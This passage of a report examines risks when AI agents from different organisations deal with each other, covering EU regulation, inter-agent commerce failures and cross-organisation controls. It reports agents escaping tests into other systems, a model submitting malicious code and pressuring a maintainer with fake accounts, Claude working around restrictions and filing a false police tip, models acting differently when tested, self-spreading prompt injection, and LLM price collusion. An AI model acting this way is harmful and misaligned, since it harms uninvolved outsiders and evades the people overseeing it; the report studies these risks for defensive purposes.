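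| Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents | August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission from August 2026 |
| Developers of systems that deal directly with people | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Developers and deployers of AI for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | Risk management, records, human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
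| Developers and deployers of high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | Much the same | 2 August 2028 |

In the high-risk categories, the developer has to document the system and design it so that it keeps logs and people can oversee it. The deployer has to follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system and keep the logs. Software like Workday's would fall into these categories if employers used it in the EU. An ordinary purchasing agent would not, because buying laptops isn't one of the listed uses. Its developer would have to make sure a human salesperson knew they were dealing with AI, but that duty doesn't require the agent to identify itself to another company's agent.

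Breaking the Act can lead to a fine, but the Act gives victims no general right to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025. After this summer's incidents, some European lawmakers want to revive the idea, though the centrist parties disagree about it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Italy has gone ahead alone, and since 30 September people harmed by AI there have had new rights to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation, and the right to claim directly from the responsible party's insurer. The right to claim from the insurer could help someone who has no contract with the company, if the company is insured.

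### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

The first big test of the AI Act concerns agents that broke into other organisations' systems while OpenAI and Anthropic were evaluating them. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office asked both companies for information because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The office received their replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or possibly January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies.

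The companies' best defence is probably that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside the laboratory, so it fits an accidental escape poorly. Some lawyers therefore think the Act does not apply to the conduct.

According to a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission won't apply the rules to the testing itself, but considers that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This policy is sensible, but the wording of the exemption doesn't obviously support it.

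The Commission has a stronger argument in Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks from developing a model as well as from selling it (KultureGeek, *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*). The violation would then be the poor risk assessment that allowed the escape, rather than the break-in. The companies could reply that Article 55 applies only to models already on the market, but that reply would be weaker for any model that was on sale when the company tested it. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also argues that even models a company never releases may fall under the Act.

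If the Commission wins, it can fine each company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The organisations whose systems the agents entered would receive none of that money and would have to sue to recover their losses.

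## What goes wrong when agents of different organisations deal with each other?

Courts and regulators mostly act after a failure, and companies find it hard to prevent one. Reid and colleagues illustrate why with an invented example of a purchase that goes wrong even though both sides have sensible controls.

### A deal above the limit

A company sends an agent to buy server hardware in an online marketplace, where each supplier has its own selling agent. Suppose the purchase goes like this:

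1. On Monday, the buying agent looks up its spending limit in the company's access system. The limit is $20,000, and the agent starts to negotiate.
2. Server maintenance interrupts the talks, which drag on for several days.
3. On Wednesday, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the access system.
4. On Thursday, the two agents agree on the quantity, the delivery date and a price of $16,000. The buying agent doesn't look up its limit again, and it closes the deal.
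5. The supplier's software confirms the order, sets the stock aside and books a carrier.

The company set the right limit a day before the agent broke it. The agent had checked its authority before the change and did not check again before acting. A human buyer could have made the same mistake, but the manager would probably have told them about the change.

If the seller had been another department of the same company, the manager could have cancelled the order on Friday morning. Because the seller is a separate company, the manager can only ask it to cancel. The buyer could refuse to pay, but that would not cancel the deal, and the seller might sue. The purchasing software that blocked the clerk's $15,000 order may not help either, because the agent makes the commitment in the marketplace, before any payment reaches that software.

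The supplier's controls are no more useful. They can confirm that the order came from the buyer's registered agent, that the price matches the one agreed and that the hardware is in stock. But the supplier can't see the system that records whether the buyer's manager still wanted to spend $16,000. By Friday the supplier may also have turned away another customer, which would give it a good reason to hold the buyer to the deal.

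That leaves the marketplace's dispute process, which works at human speed. Reid and colleagues treat this as a general feature of dealings between organisations. Once an agent has made a commitment, its principal can get out of it only if the other side agrees, or if the contract or the law allows it.

Information is even harder to take back than an order for hardware. If the buying agent mentions a customer's personal details or the company's maximum budget, the supplier can't forget them, and its agent may already have used the budget in the negotiation. The customer may have agreed that only the buyer could use the personal details, but nothing attached to the message enforces that agreement.

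### Two sets of records, two meanings

Suppose the company wants to reconstruct the negotiation. Its log shows that one copy of its purchasing agent checked the limit on Monday and closed a deal on Thursday. The supplier's log shows an order from a marketplace account. Someone has to match the copy to the account and put the messages in sequence. But the two companies may use different names for the same agent, and the supplier may have kept only the final order.

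Each company could also have altered its own log, and neither has to show its log to the other unless a contract or a court requires it. The companies can therefore still dispute the cause even if both logs are complete and accurate. This weakens several other tools, because auditors, insurers and courts all need to know which side's agent made the mistake.

Agents can misunderstand each other even when the logs contain no mistake. For example, both agents might enter 14 March in a form's "deadline" field. The buyer means the day the servers must arrive, while the supplier means the day they leave the warehouse. The form is complete, the dates match and the software accepts it. Each agent does exactly what its principal would want, and nobody notices a problem until the servers are late.

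Inside one company, a structured handoff works fairly well because the same people decide what every field means. Between companies, it catches empty fields but not fields that the two sides understand differently. Reid and colleagues give "authorised" as another risky word. A buyer's agent might use it for any purchase within its limit, while a supplier's agent might take it to mean that a manager has approved that particular purchase. They add that an attacker could exploit such differences.

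People also misunderstand each other's contracts, but two human buyers who negotiate for a week usually ask a few questions that expose the confusion. Two agents might do the same, but there is no guarantee that they will.

### Instructions that spread

Hidden instructions in a message or web page can do more harm when they tell an agent to pass them on. Lee and Tiwari (2024), as described by Reid and colleagues, called this "prompt infection" because the instructions spread like a computer virus from each agent that obeys to the agents it deals with.

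The instructions can also spread through a tool that many agents share. If attackers tamper with a popular online translation service, for example, its answers can carry harmful instructions to every company whose agent uses it. Those companies may have no other connection. Each one sees only a small oddity in its own logs, perhaps an unexpected request to an outside address, and has no reason to suspect that dozens of others have seen the same thing.

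One risk assessment of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, found 506 attempts to plant instructions there within 72 hours. One account made 60 duplicate posts. These figures do not show how many agents obeyed. Another investigation found that anyone could edit existing posts without logging in, so a post could become dangerous after an agent's owner had checked it.

An agent also cannot easily tell how many parties it is dealing with. Moltbook had over 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers could trace them to only about 17,000 people. If an agent judges a supplier by how many other agents recommend it, one person running a thousand agents can produce a thousand recommendations.

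Agents can also persuade each other without hidden instructions. In experiments where several agents debated a question, adding one persuasive but dishonest agent cut the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Reid and colleagues connect this to training that makes models cooperative, which is useful when they serve customers but becomes a risk when they deal with strangers.

### Patterns that no participant can see

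Some failures don't involve any error or attack. Suppose 100,000 households use agents to find the cheapest electricity, and one of three suppliers cuts its price slightly. All the agents switch to it on the same day. The supplier can't serve them at that price, so it raises the price, and the agents all move to the next supplier, which then has the same problem.

Reid and colleagues predict a failure in which every agent does what its owner asked. Each supplier would see customers arriving and leaving but not why, and testing any single agent would reveal nothing wrong. Their closest real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, which briefly took about $1 trillion off the value of American shares. Automated trading contributed to the crash, but the trading programs were not language models.

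Two such patterns are easier to study in a laboratory. In one, agents use up a shared resource. In the other, sellers' agents keep prices high without agreeing to do so.

### Five agents and a lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim to test whether language-model agents can share a resource without exhausting it. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, see what the others took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton maximum. If the stock falls below five tons, the fish die out.

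The group can safely take 50 tons a month, or 10 tons each. If each agent takes 12 tons instead, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and the third month's catch empties the lake. The extra 2 tons might look harmless to the agent taking it, but when every agent does the same, none of them has any fish left to catch.

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on this and on two similar problems, about a shared pasture and a polluted river. They ran each problem five times per model, for up to 12 simulated months. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full period in 8 of its 15 runs, and most models never did. When the researchers added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare, GPT-4o's groups kept the resource going in 5 of 15 runs. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%.

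Those models are now very old. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer ones, most of them small, in a changed version of the fishing game. Each agent needed seven tons of fish a month to survive, or 35 for the group, and the lake could supply 50. Even so, every agent survived for 12 rounds in only 21 of 40 runs.

In another 40 runs, Rehm let the agents write rules as short computer programs and vote on them. The rules could do things such as limit catches or move money between agents. The number of successes rose to 30. This improvement is promising but uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons in the study.

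Making rules barely helped when the lake shrank until it could feed only four of the five agents. Groups with rules succeeded in 1 of 40 runs, and groups without rules never succeeded. The agents often proposed removing a member, which would have saved the rest, but nearly always voted against it. In a separate test of one such law, 8% of votes were in favour when the preview named the agent to be removed, compared with 55% when the removal would happen only in a future crisis. A shared reserve of 100 units raised successes to 11 of 40, mostly because the agents redistributed it and kept everyone alive.

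Companies whose agents draw on the same reservoir or power line could face a similar problem. But GovSim gives its agents neutral instructions, while a company would probably tell its agent about any quota. Whoever runs the power line can also cut off a user who takes too much. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that GovSim's agents all have identical rights, which is rarely true of businesses. The experiments show that competent agents can ruin a shared resource when nobody enforces a limit, but they don't show how often deployed agents will do so.

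Smarter models don't necessarily solve this by themselves. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation, and in which capable models failed to coordinate even when they had nothing to lose by it.

### Sellers that never agree on a price

A seller that cuts its price wins customers from its rivals, but if the rivals follow, everyone earns less. Sellers can avoid this by agreeing to keep prices high, which is usually illegal. Each seller can also decide on its own not to cut its price because a cut would start a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it is much harder to prosecute because competition law generally requires an agreement.

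In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether language models collude without being told to. Two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and kept short notes for itself. The agents could not communicate, and the researchers told them only to maximise long-run profit.

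Each product cost 1.00 to make. The competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone, was 1.47. A monopolist that owned both products would have charged 1.92. The agents settled above 1.47 under both instructions the researchers tried. The instruction that mentioned that lower prices usually bring more sales led to an average price of about 1.69. The one that stressed profit led to higher prices, which sometimes exceeded 1.92.

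A company could easily choose between those two instructions without realising that it was choosing a pricing policy. An auditor who read them would find nothing about coordinating with rivals or keeping prices up.

Fish and colleagues also found that notes about avoiding a price war partly explain the high prices. When they rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent charged more than it had with its original notes. This is better evidence than the notes alone, since a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

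In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instruction that stressed profit. After two years of progress in AI, prices were still well above the competitive level. The average was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopolist's, and the median was 1.72.

In real markets, competitors may well use different models. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) studied markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from four companies with reasoning set as low as possible. Lee ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The profit column below shows the sellers' gain over competitive profits as a share of the most they could have gained by acting as one monopolist.

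| Models used by the four sellers | Average price | Share of the possible extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 1.91 | 79% |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 72% |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 24% |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT sellers earned less than they would have by competing, and their customers fared even worse. Prices drifted so high that many customers stopped buying, and the agents never settled on better prices. Similarly, in 4 of the 20 Gemini runs, all the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00. In their notes, they described this as stable cooperation, although each was earning less than half of what it would have earned by competing.

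Mixing models did not reliably protect customers. On average, the mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than the single-model markets, and the combination of Gemini and Claude was the most collusive of all. The market with one of each model appeared much less collusive, but 3 of its 20 runs still ended close to monopoly profits, and correcting for the number of comparisons weakens the evidence that it differs from the single-model markets.

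Lee also found that the seller most responsible for high prices did not gain the most. Gemini started at the highest price and settled at the highest, while DeepSeek and Claude priced slightly below it and took more of the profit. A regulator that used profit to identify the seller responsible would therefore tend to pick the wrong one.

These markets are much simpler than real ones. No new seller can enter, costs never change and no manager questions a fall in sales. The experiments therefore don't show that agents are raising prices in any shop today, but they do show that such agents can keep prices high without instructions or messages, and that small changes in wording or in the mix of models can strongly affect the results.

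### German petrol stations

Better evidence about real prices comes from older software. Automatic pricing programs became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how these programs affected competition. No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of the changes they found occurred around the time the software spread.

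A station that adopts new software may differ from its neighbours in other ways, such as having a more ambitious manager. To reduce this problem, the researchers used decisions by the brands' headquarters to predict which stations would adopt, because those decisions are less likely to depend on conditions at any one station.

In an earlier version of the study, released as a working paper, Assad reports that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. Reid and colleagues give a figure of roughly 36% for markets with two or three stations.

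Single adopters and stations with no competitors did not gain, as they should have if the software had only helped stations to predict demand or cut waste. We would expect this pattern if the programs had learned not to undercut each other. But the researchers inferred which stations used the software and did not observe how it worked, and the software did not use language models. The study makes the laboratory results more believable but does not show that today's agents have the same effect.

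Nearly all the tools that companies use to control risk are poorly suited to detecting high prices. The company that owns the agent makes more money, so its managers have little reason to investigate, its auditors find healthy accounts and its insurer receives no claim. Customers bear the loss, but they see only that petrol is expensive.

### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

Pricing experiments leave out most of what a buyer's agent does. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft researchers, covers more of it. It simulates a market in which customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for an order.

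The best models came close to the ideal result for customers when the search returned the right businesses, but did much worse when they had more options. Every model also strongly tended to accept the first offer it received, so replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as making a better offer.

In the server purchase, a supplier could therefore win the order by having the fastest agent, and the buyer's records would show a reasonable deal at a price within the limit. However, the customers and businesses were fictional, and the models date from 2025. A company could also fix much of this weakness with a simple rule that its agent must wait for several offers.

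### Harm to people who never agreed to deal

The buyer and supplier chose to use the marketplace, but in 2026 agents also affected people and organisations that had made no such choice.

In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the model's usual safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

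The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked no less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. A company therefore can't assume that an agent will leave outsiders alone just because it says that attacking them would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may disappear in real use.

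Since the safeguards were off, the incident is weak evidence of how often the version that companies rent would do this. It better illustrates the position of the maintainer, who had no contract with the institute or Anthropic, had not agreed to any test, and had to judge the code and the accounts as they would any others.

Anthropic described more cases in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Usually it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

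In one of these cases, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip in July to the Philadelphia police's website for tips about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably wasted little police time. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", as Fortune and The Business Times reported.

The delay is more worrying than the tip. Anthropic did not notice the problem in its logs, and the police, who had the tip, presumably had no reason to connect it with an AI company. As in the server purchase, the evidence was split between two organisations' records, but these two had no dealings with each other and so no reason to compare them. A developer with far fewer staff to examine its logs might never have found the tip.

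### One supplier, hundreds of customers

An attacker can also get into a system through an agent that does nothing wrong itself. Drift, from the American company Salesloft, is an AI chat assistant that talks to potential customers on businesses' websites. Many businesses connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records, so that it could save what it learned. Each connection relied on an access token.

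In August 2025 attackers used tokens stolen from Drift to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of more than 700 organisations, according to an estimate by Google's security researchers. The victims included the security companies Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. The attackers searched the data for passwords and keys that would let them into other systems.

Even good staff training, multi-factor authentication and detailed logs at the customer could do little to stop this, because the attackers didn't log in as staff. Salesforce received requests with valid tokens from a product that the customer had approved. Each business had separately made the fairly ordinary decision to connect a chat assistant, and together those decisions created a common-cause failure across hundreds of organisations.

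Narrower permissions would have reduced the damage, as they would have for PocketOS, because a chat assistant seldom needs to read every customer record. But a customer that limited its own token would have protected only itself. Only Salesloft could protect every customer's token, and only Salesloft and Salesforce were well placed to notice that many customers had the same problem at once.

### How common are these dealings?

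Agents from different companies still seem to bargain with each other only rarely. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that companies seldom deliberately connected agents even within their own organisation, apart from coding tools that start helper agents. The narrow customer-service systems that dealt with outsiders often had only one agent active at a time.

This finding comes from conversations with selected companies, including online marketplaces, insurers and firms that sell agents. It is a reasonable description of what cautious companies were doing, but it is not a survey, and Reid and colleagues give no count of agents or transactions. It may also be out of date, because this field changes a lot in half a year.

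In several existing systems, one organisation's agent deals with a person at another organisation. Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate within set limits with suppliers' human negotiators. Freight companies such as DHL use agents from HappyRobot to agree rates with carriers, most of which still have people answering the phone. If those suppliers and carriers bought agents too, both sides could be automated without either company planning it.

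Consumers may start using agents to deal with other organisations sooner than companies do, because no compliance department has to approve a household's agent. Payment firms are already preparing for this. In January 2026 Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets some bank customers authorise an agent to buy things for them and shows the shop that an agent is making the purchase. Visa and Stripe introduced similar services at about the same time.

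The recorded failures are consistent with this. The false tip, the attack on the software project and the Drift thefts all crossed from one organisation to another, but none began with two companies' agents making a deal. The server purchase is still hypothetical. However, public databases of AI incidents mostly contain harms that became news, and a company that overpaid a supplier by $6,000 has little reason to announce it. The lack of reported cases is therefore only weak evidence that such deals don't go wrong.

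## What shared arrangements would let the controls reach across organisations?

The manager's correction to the spending limit on Wednesday could not stop Thursday's $16,000 server deal because it applied only within the buyer's own access system. To affect the supplier, the correction would have needed a rule that both companies had accepted and software that applied that rule to both. The table below lists the main arrangements that Reid and colleagues propose for organisations that share a marketplace or platform.

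| Arrangement | How it works | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable identity | Each agent has its own credential, tied to a principal that others can check | Nobody can tell whose agent acted |
| Proof of authority | The principal signs a limited permission, which others can recheck and the principal can withdraw | Deals the principal did not authorise |
| Joined logs | Each organisation signs its own records, and shared identifiers link them | Records that don't match or that someone has altered |
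| Agreed vocabulary | The rules define words such as "deadline" | One word with two meanings |
| Confirmation of terms | Both agents restate the terms before the deal binds anyone | Misunderstandings and outdated instructions |
| Cooling-off period | Either principal can cancel for a set time | Commitments that one side cannot reverse |
| Joint testing | Members' agents meet in a closed environment | Failures that appear only between agents |
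| Shared incident reports | Members tell each other what went wrong | Attacks that look like a small oddity to each victim |
| Automatic halts | Software slows or stops activity when it detects a dangerous pattern | Stampedes, exhausted resources and high prices |

Identity comes first because several of the other shared arrangements depend on it. For example, a marketplace can't keep out a dishonest agent if the agent's owner can return under a new name.

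### One purchase, from identity to dispute

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a public set of rules for purchases by agents. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* is written mainly with shoppers in mind, but suppose the marketplace adopts it for the server purchase:

1. The marketplace confirms that the buyer is a real company and gives its agent a credential. AP2 leaves this step to other systems. According to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol can establish who the agent is.
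2. On Monday the manager signs a permission, called an open mandate, to buy servers for up to $20,000. The manager reads it on a screen that ordinary software controls, because AP2 prohibits a language model there. The mandate names the agent's cryptographic key, so a different agent can't use it.
3. On Thursday the agents agree on a price, and the supplier signs an offer that states the quantity, the delivery date and the price of $16,000.
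4. The buying agent signs a closed mandate for that offer. The mandate contains a hash, a short code calculated from the offer's text. Changing the price by even a dollar would produce a different hash.
5. The supplier's software checks the goods against the manager's permission, and the payment provider checks the payment. AP2 requires fixed code to make these checks, even at a company that otherwise uses a language model.
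6. The supplier and its payment processor return signed receipts.
7. If the buyer later disputes the deal, an arbitrator recalculates the hashes and checks that the mandates and receipts match.

The unwanted deal passes all these checks because Monday's mandate still allows $20,000. The signed record would probably help the supplier in the dispute by proving that it had good reason to rely on the higher figure.

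AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. If the buyer's access system issued a new mandate each morning, Thursday's mandate would carry the corrected limit of $10,000, and the deal would fail. The supplier could also check that the mandate is still valid just before closing. That would catch a change made minutes earlier, but only if the manager's correction had reached the system used for the check. For a $16,000 purchase, the extra check seems worthwhile.

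A cooling-off period would help even if both of these failed. The marketplace could notify the manager on Thursday and accept a cancellation until noon on Friday. The supplier would have to hold the servers in the meantime, and a buyer could abuse this by reserving stock from ten suppliers and cancelling nine orders. A cancellation fee of 1%, or $160, would discourage that while keeping it cheap to cancel an order made by honest mistake.

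AP2 does not stop the two companies from reading "deadline" differently. The International Chamber of Commerce has published standard terms, called Incoterms, since 1936 to prevent this sort of confusion between traders. They define where a seller's responsibility for goods ends and the buyer's begins. A marketplace could adopt similar definitions, and could make each agent restate the terms in full before closing a deal, for instance "the servers reach our warehouse by 14 March".

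A company might also worry that a supplier who can see its $20,000 limit will never offer a lower price. Under AP2, the supplier checks one mandate about the goods and the payment provider checks another about the money, so the company can keep the limit from the supplier by putting it in the second. Agents using AP2 should also reveal only the parts of a permission that the checker needs.

It is harder to stop an agent from reusing a permission. AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, so that it can't make several purchases on one permission. But this rule works only if the agent's software follows it. A faulty agent might send the same mandate to two suppliers, neither of which would know about the other. The payment provider is better placed to notice and refuse the second payment.

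### What does a signature prove?

A digital signature proves that someone with a particular secret key signed a text and that nobody has changed it since. Signing a log entry commits the signer to that version of events but, as Reid and colleagues note, does not prove that the recorded action happened.

| Question in the dispute | What the signed records show |
|---|---|
| Did the supplier offer the servers for $16,000? | Yes, unless someone else had its key |
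| Did the manager permit $20,000? | Yes, but not that the manager meant to |
| Was the permission still in force on Thursday? | Only that it had not expired |
| Had a malicious web page misled the agent? | Nothing, unless the buyer logged what the agent read |
| Did the servers arrive? | Nothing |

The exception for stolen keys matters in practice. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign hackers used a stolen signing key to forge access tokens for government email accounts. They took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. Software that checked only the signatures would have accepted the forged tokens.

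Delivery needs separate evidence. AP2 allows a payment to wait until delivery, but a proposed extension, *draft-stone-vcap-ap2-binding-00*, points out that AP2 does not define what counts as confirmation of delivery or how anyone would verify it. For a shipment of servers, having a person count the boxes may still be the best check.

Signed logs make past records harder to alter. If each entry includes the hash of the one before, deleting an entry breaks every later link. A company can still omit something before it signs. The supplier's log would reveal a missing message between the two agents, but nobody else has a copy of what the buying agent read or considered on its own. The marketplace would also have to decide how long members keep their records and who may demand them, because AP2 specifies neither.

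### Testing, reporting and stopping together

No company can test the whole marketplace alone, because it has only its own agents. Reid and colleagues suggest a shared test environment that each company's agent can enter. Companies would have to let their agents deal with the others, but wouldn't necessarily have to reveal their models or instructions. Where no such environment exists, a company can build imitations of the other companies' agents, but its results then depend on how closely the imitations behave like the real ones.

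Joint testing quickly gets expensive as membership grows. Fifty members with one agent each make 1,225 possible pairs, and one member's new model changes 49 of them. Testing pairs would also miss failures that involve many agents, such as when electricity customers' agents all switch supplier on the same day. The operator would probably have to test random groups of agents, and repeat the tests when several members have changed models.

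Competitors do sometimes cooperate on this sort of problem. In a 2025 trial run by Swift, the bank messaging network, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Incident reports between members could work in a similar way. A company whose agent received a strange instruction from a translation service could report the instruction and the service without naming any customers. (Insurers may want to build incident databases of their own.)

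Such reports would not reach everyone an agent harms. The Philadelphia police, for example, would not have belonged to any marketplace that warned its members about Claude's false tip. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that American guidance on rogue agents leaves victims dangerously exposed.

Automatic halts are meant for failures that develop too fast for people to respond. Stock exchanges provide the usual model. American exchanges pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, pause again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. An agents' marketplace could start with a milder rule that limits how many customers can switch electricity supplier in an hour.

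Reid and colleagues want the triggers for halts on shared resources to stay secret, so that agents can't exploit them. Stock exchanges publish theirs, which lets traders plan but may also encourage them to sell before a halt. A marketplace could publish what a halt does and who can lift it, but keep the exact threshold secret.

High prices are a poor trigger for automatic action. Reid and colleagues suggest suspending sellers whose prices rise together, but prices also rise together when everyone's costs go up. The operator should at least investigate first, though it may be reluctant to if it takes a percentage of every sale.

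### Who can fine or expel a member?

When nobody enforces a rule, the companies that follow it are mostly those that would have behaved well anyway. Card networks, clearing houses and aviation use different kinds of pressure to get rivals to follow common rules.

Visa and Mastercard set rules for the banks and payment companies in their networks. When a customer disputes a payment, the customer's bank can reverse it, and the shop's bank can contest the reversal with evidence. If the two can't agree, the network decides. The networks can also fine a bank, which often passes the fine on to the shop at fault. A bank that drops a shop for serious violations adds it to a list that other banks check, so the shop may struggle to accept cards anywhere.

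Card networks have also found a good way to deal with members that won't pay for security. In October 2015 they changed the rules on counterfeit fraud in most American shops so that, if only one side of a payment had adopted chip technology, the other side bore the loss. A marketplace for agents could likewise make a supplier that skips the check on a mandate pay for any deal the check would have stopped.

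A clearing house goes further by standing between the two sides of a financial trade. If one side fails, the clearing house still pays the other, using collateral collected in advance. If the collateral runs out, other members share the loss. In September 2018, a Norwegian electricity trader's losses exceeded the trader's collateral at Nasdaq Clearing by €114 million. Nasdaq paid €7 million of this and the other members paid €107 million.

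Sharing losses gives members a strong reason to demand strict entry rules, but doesn't guarantee that they get them. Sweden's financial regulator later fined Nasdaq Clearing over failings connected to the case. The model also only partly suits agents. A clearing house can calculate each evening how much a trader might lose, but nobody can yet calculate the potential loss from an agent that might leak a customer list.

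Aviation incident reporting depends on protecting people who admit mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots and others report to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can punish pilots, but it generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports, but it can't use them to calculate how often something happens, because reporting is voluntary.

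| System | Who can punish | Main sanction | Why members accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card network | The network | Fines, loss of card payments | Shops and banks need the customers |
| Clearing house | The clearing house, under a regulator | Fines, suspension, loss of collateral | Trading partners want guaranteed payment |
| Aviation reporting | The FAA, not NASA | Fines, suspended licences | Reporting protects the pilot |
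| Agents' marketplace | The operator | Suspension, or whatever its terms allow | Members want access to its buyers and sellers |
| Open internet | No common body | None | Not applicable |

So an individual marketplace has a body that could punish its members, but no such body covers all agents. Amazon recently showed what a platform can do when it blocked purchases by Muse, Meta's assistant. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta's AI Shopping Agent Reveals*, Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself as an agent and seemed to store customers' passwords. Meta replied that it keeps passwords in secure storage that the model never reads.

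Amazon may be right about the security risk, but it also wrote the rule, judged the case and has its own shopping assistant. A card network isn't neutral either, but the disputes it handles are usually between two other companies. A marketplace for agents would be more credible if it sent contested suspensions to an outside arbitrator.

### What exists at the end of 2026

Agents can already communicate across organisations. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects them to tools and data, and the A2A protocol carries messages between agents. Google's announcement, *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open and secure standard for agentic payments*, describes AP2 as an extension of A2A that also relies on MCP. AP2 works with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which covers the rest of an online purchase.

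In April Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, which replace passwords. FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a working group on how agents prove that they act for a user, and assigned the work on payments to an existing group. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a way to record what the user authorised. The groups still had to write the standards, with AP2 and Verifiable Intent as starting points. FIDO also certifies products, so it could presumably withdraw a certificate, but doing so would not settle disputes over purchases.

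In February the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which drew more than 600 responses. In August NIST's *Back to the Future* warned that people were sharing their own passwords with agents. It recommended giving agents separate identities and narrow, short-lived permissions. Existing standards can already provide most of this inside a company.

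One of those standards ties an access token to a secret key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. This would have helped in the Drift thefts. NIST considers consumers' agents a harder case, because companies have little control over how those agents identify themselves.

In October, NIST's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that they include tracing each agent to whoever launched it, making its access revocable, and keeping a record that the agent can't alter. NIST accepts that current technology does not fully meet all ten. It plans demonstrations and a practical guide, but it can't require private companies to adopt what they recommend.

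There are many protocols, but adoption lags far behind. Infosecurity Magazine says that no protocol for identifying agents between companies has yet been widely adopted. Amazon instead asks agents to identify themselves with a line of text in their requests, which any program could copy or omit. Mastercard's and Visa's services for agents are in use, but FIDO's announcement gives no figure for purchases made under AP2 or Verifiable Intent.

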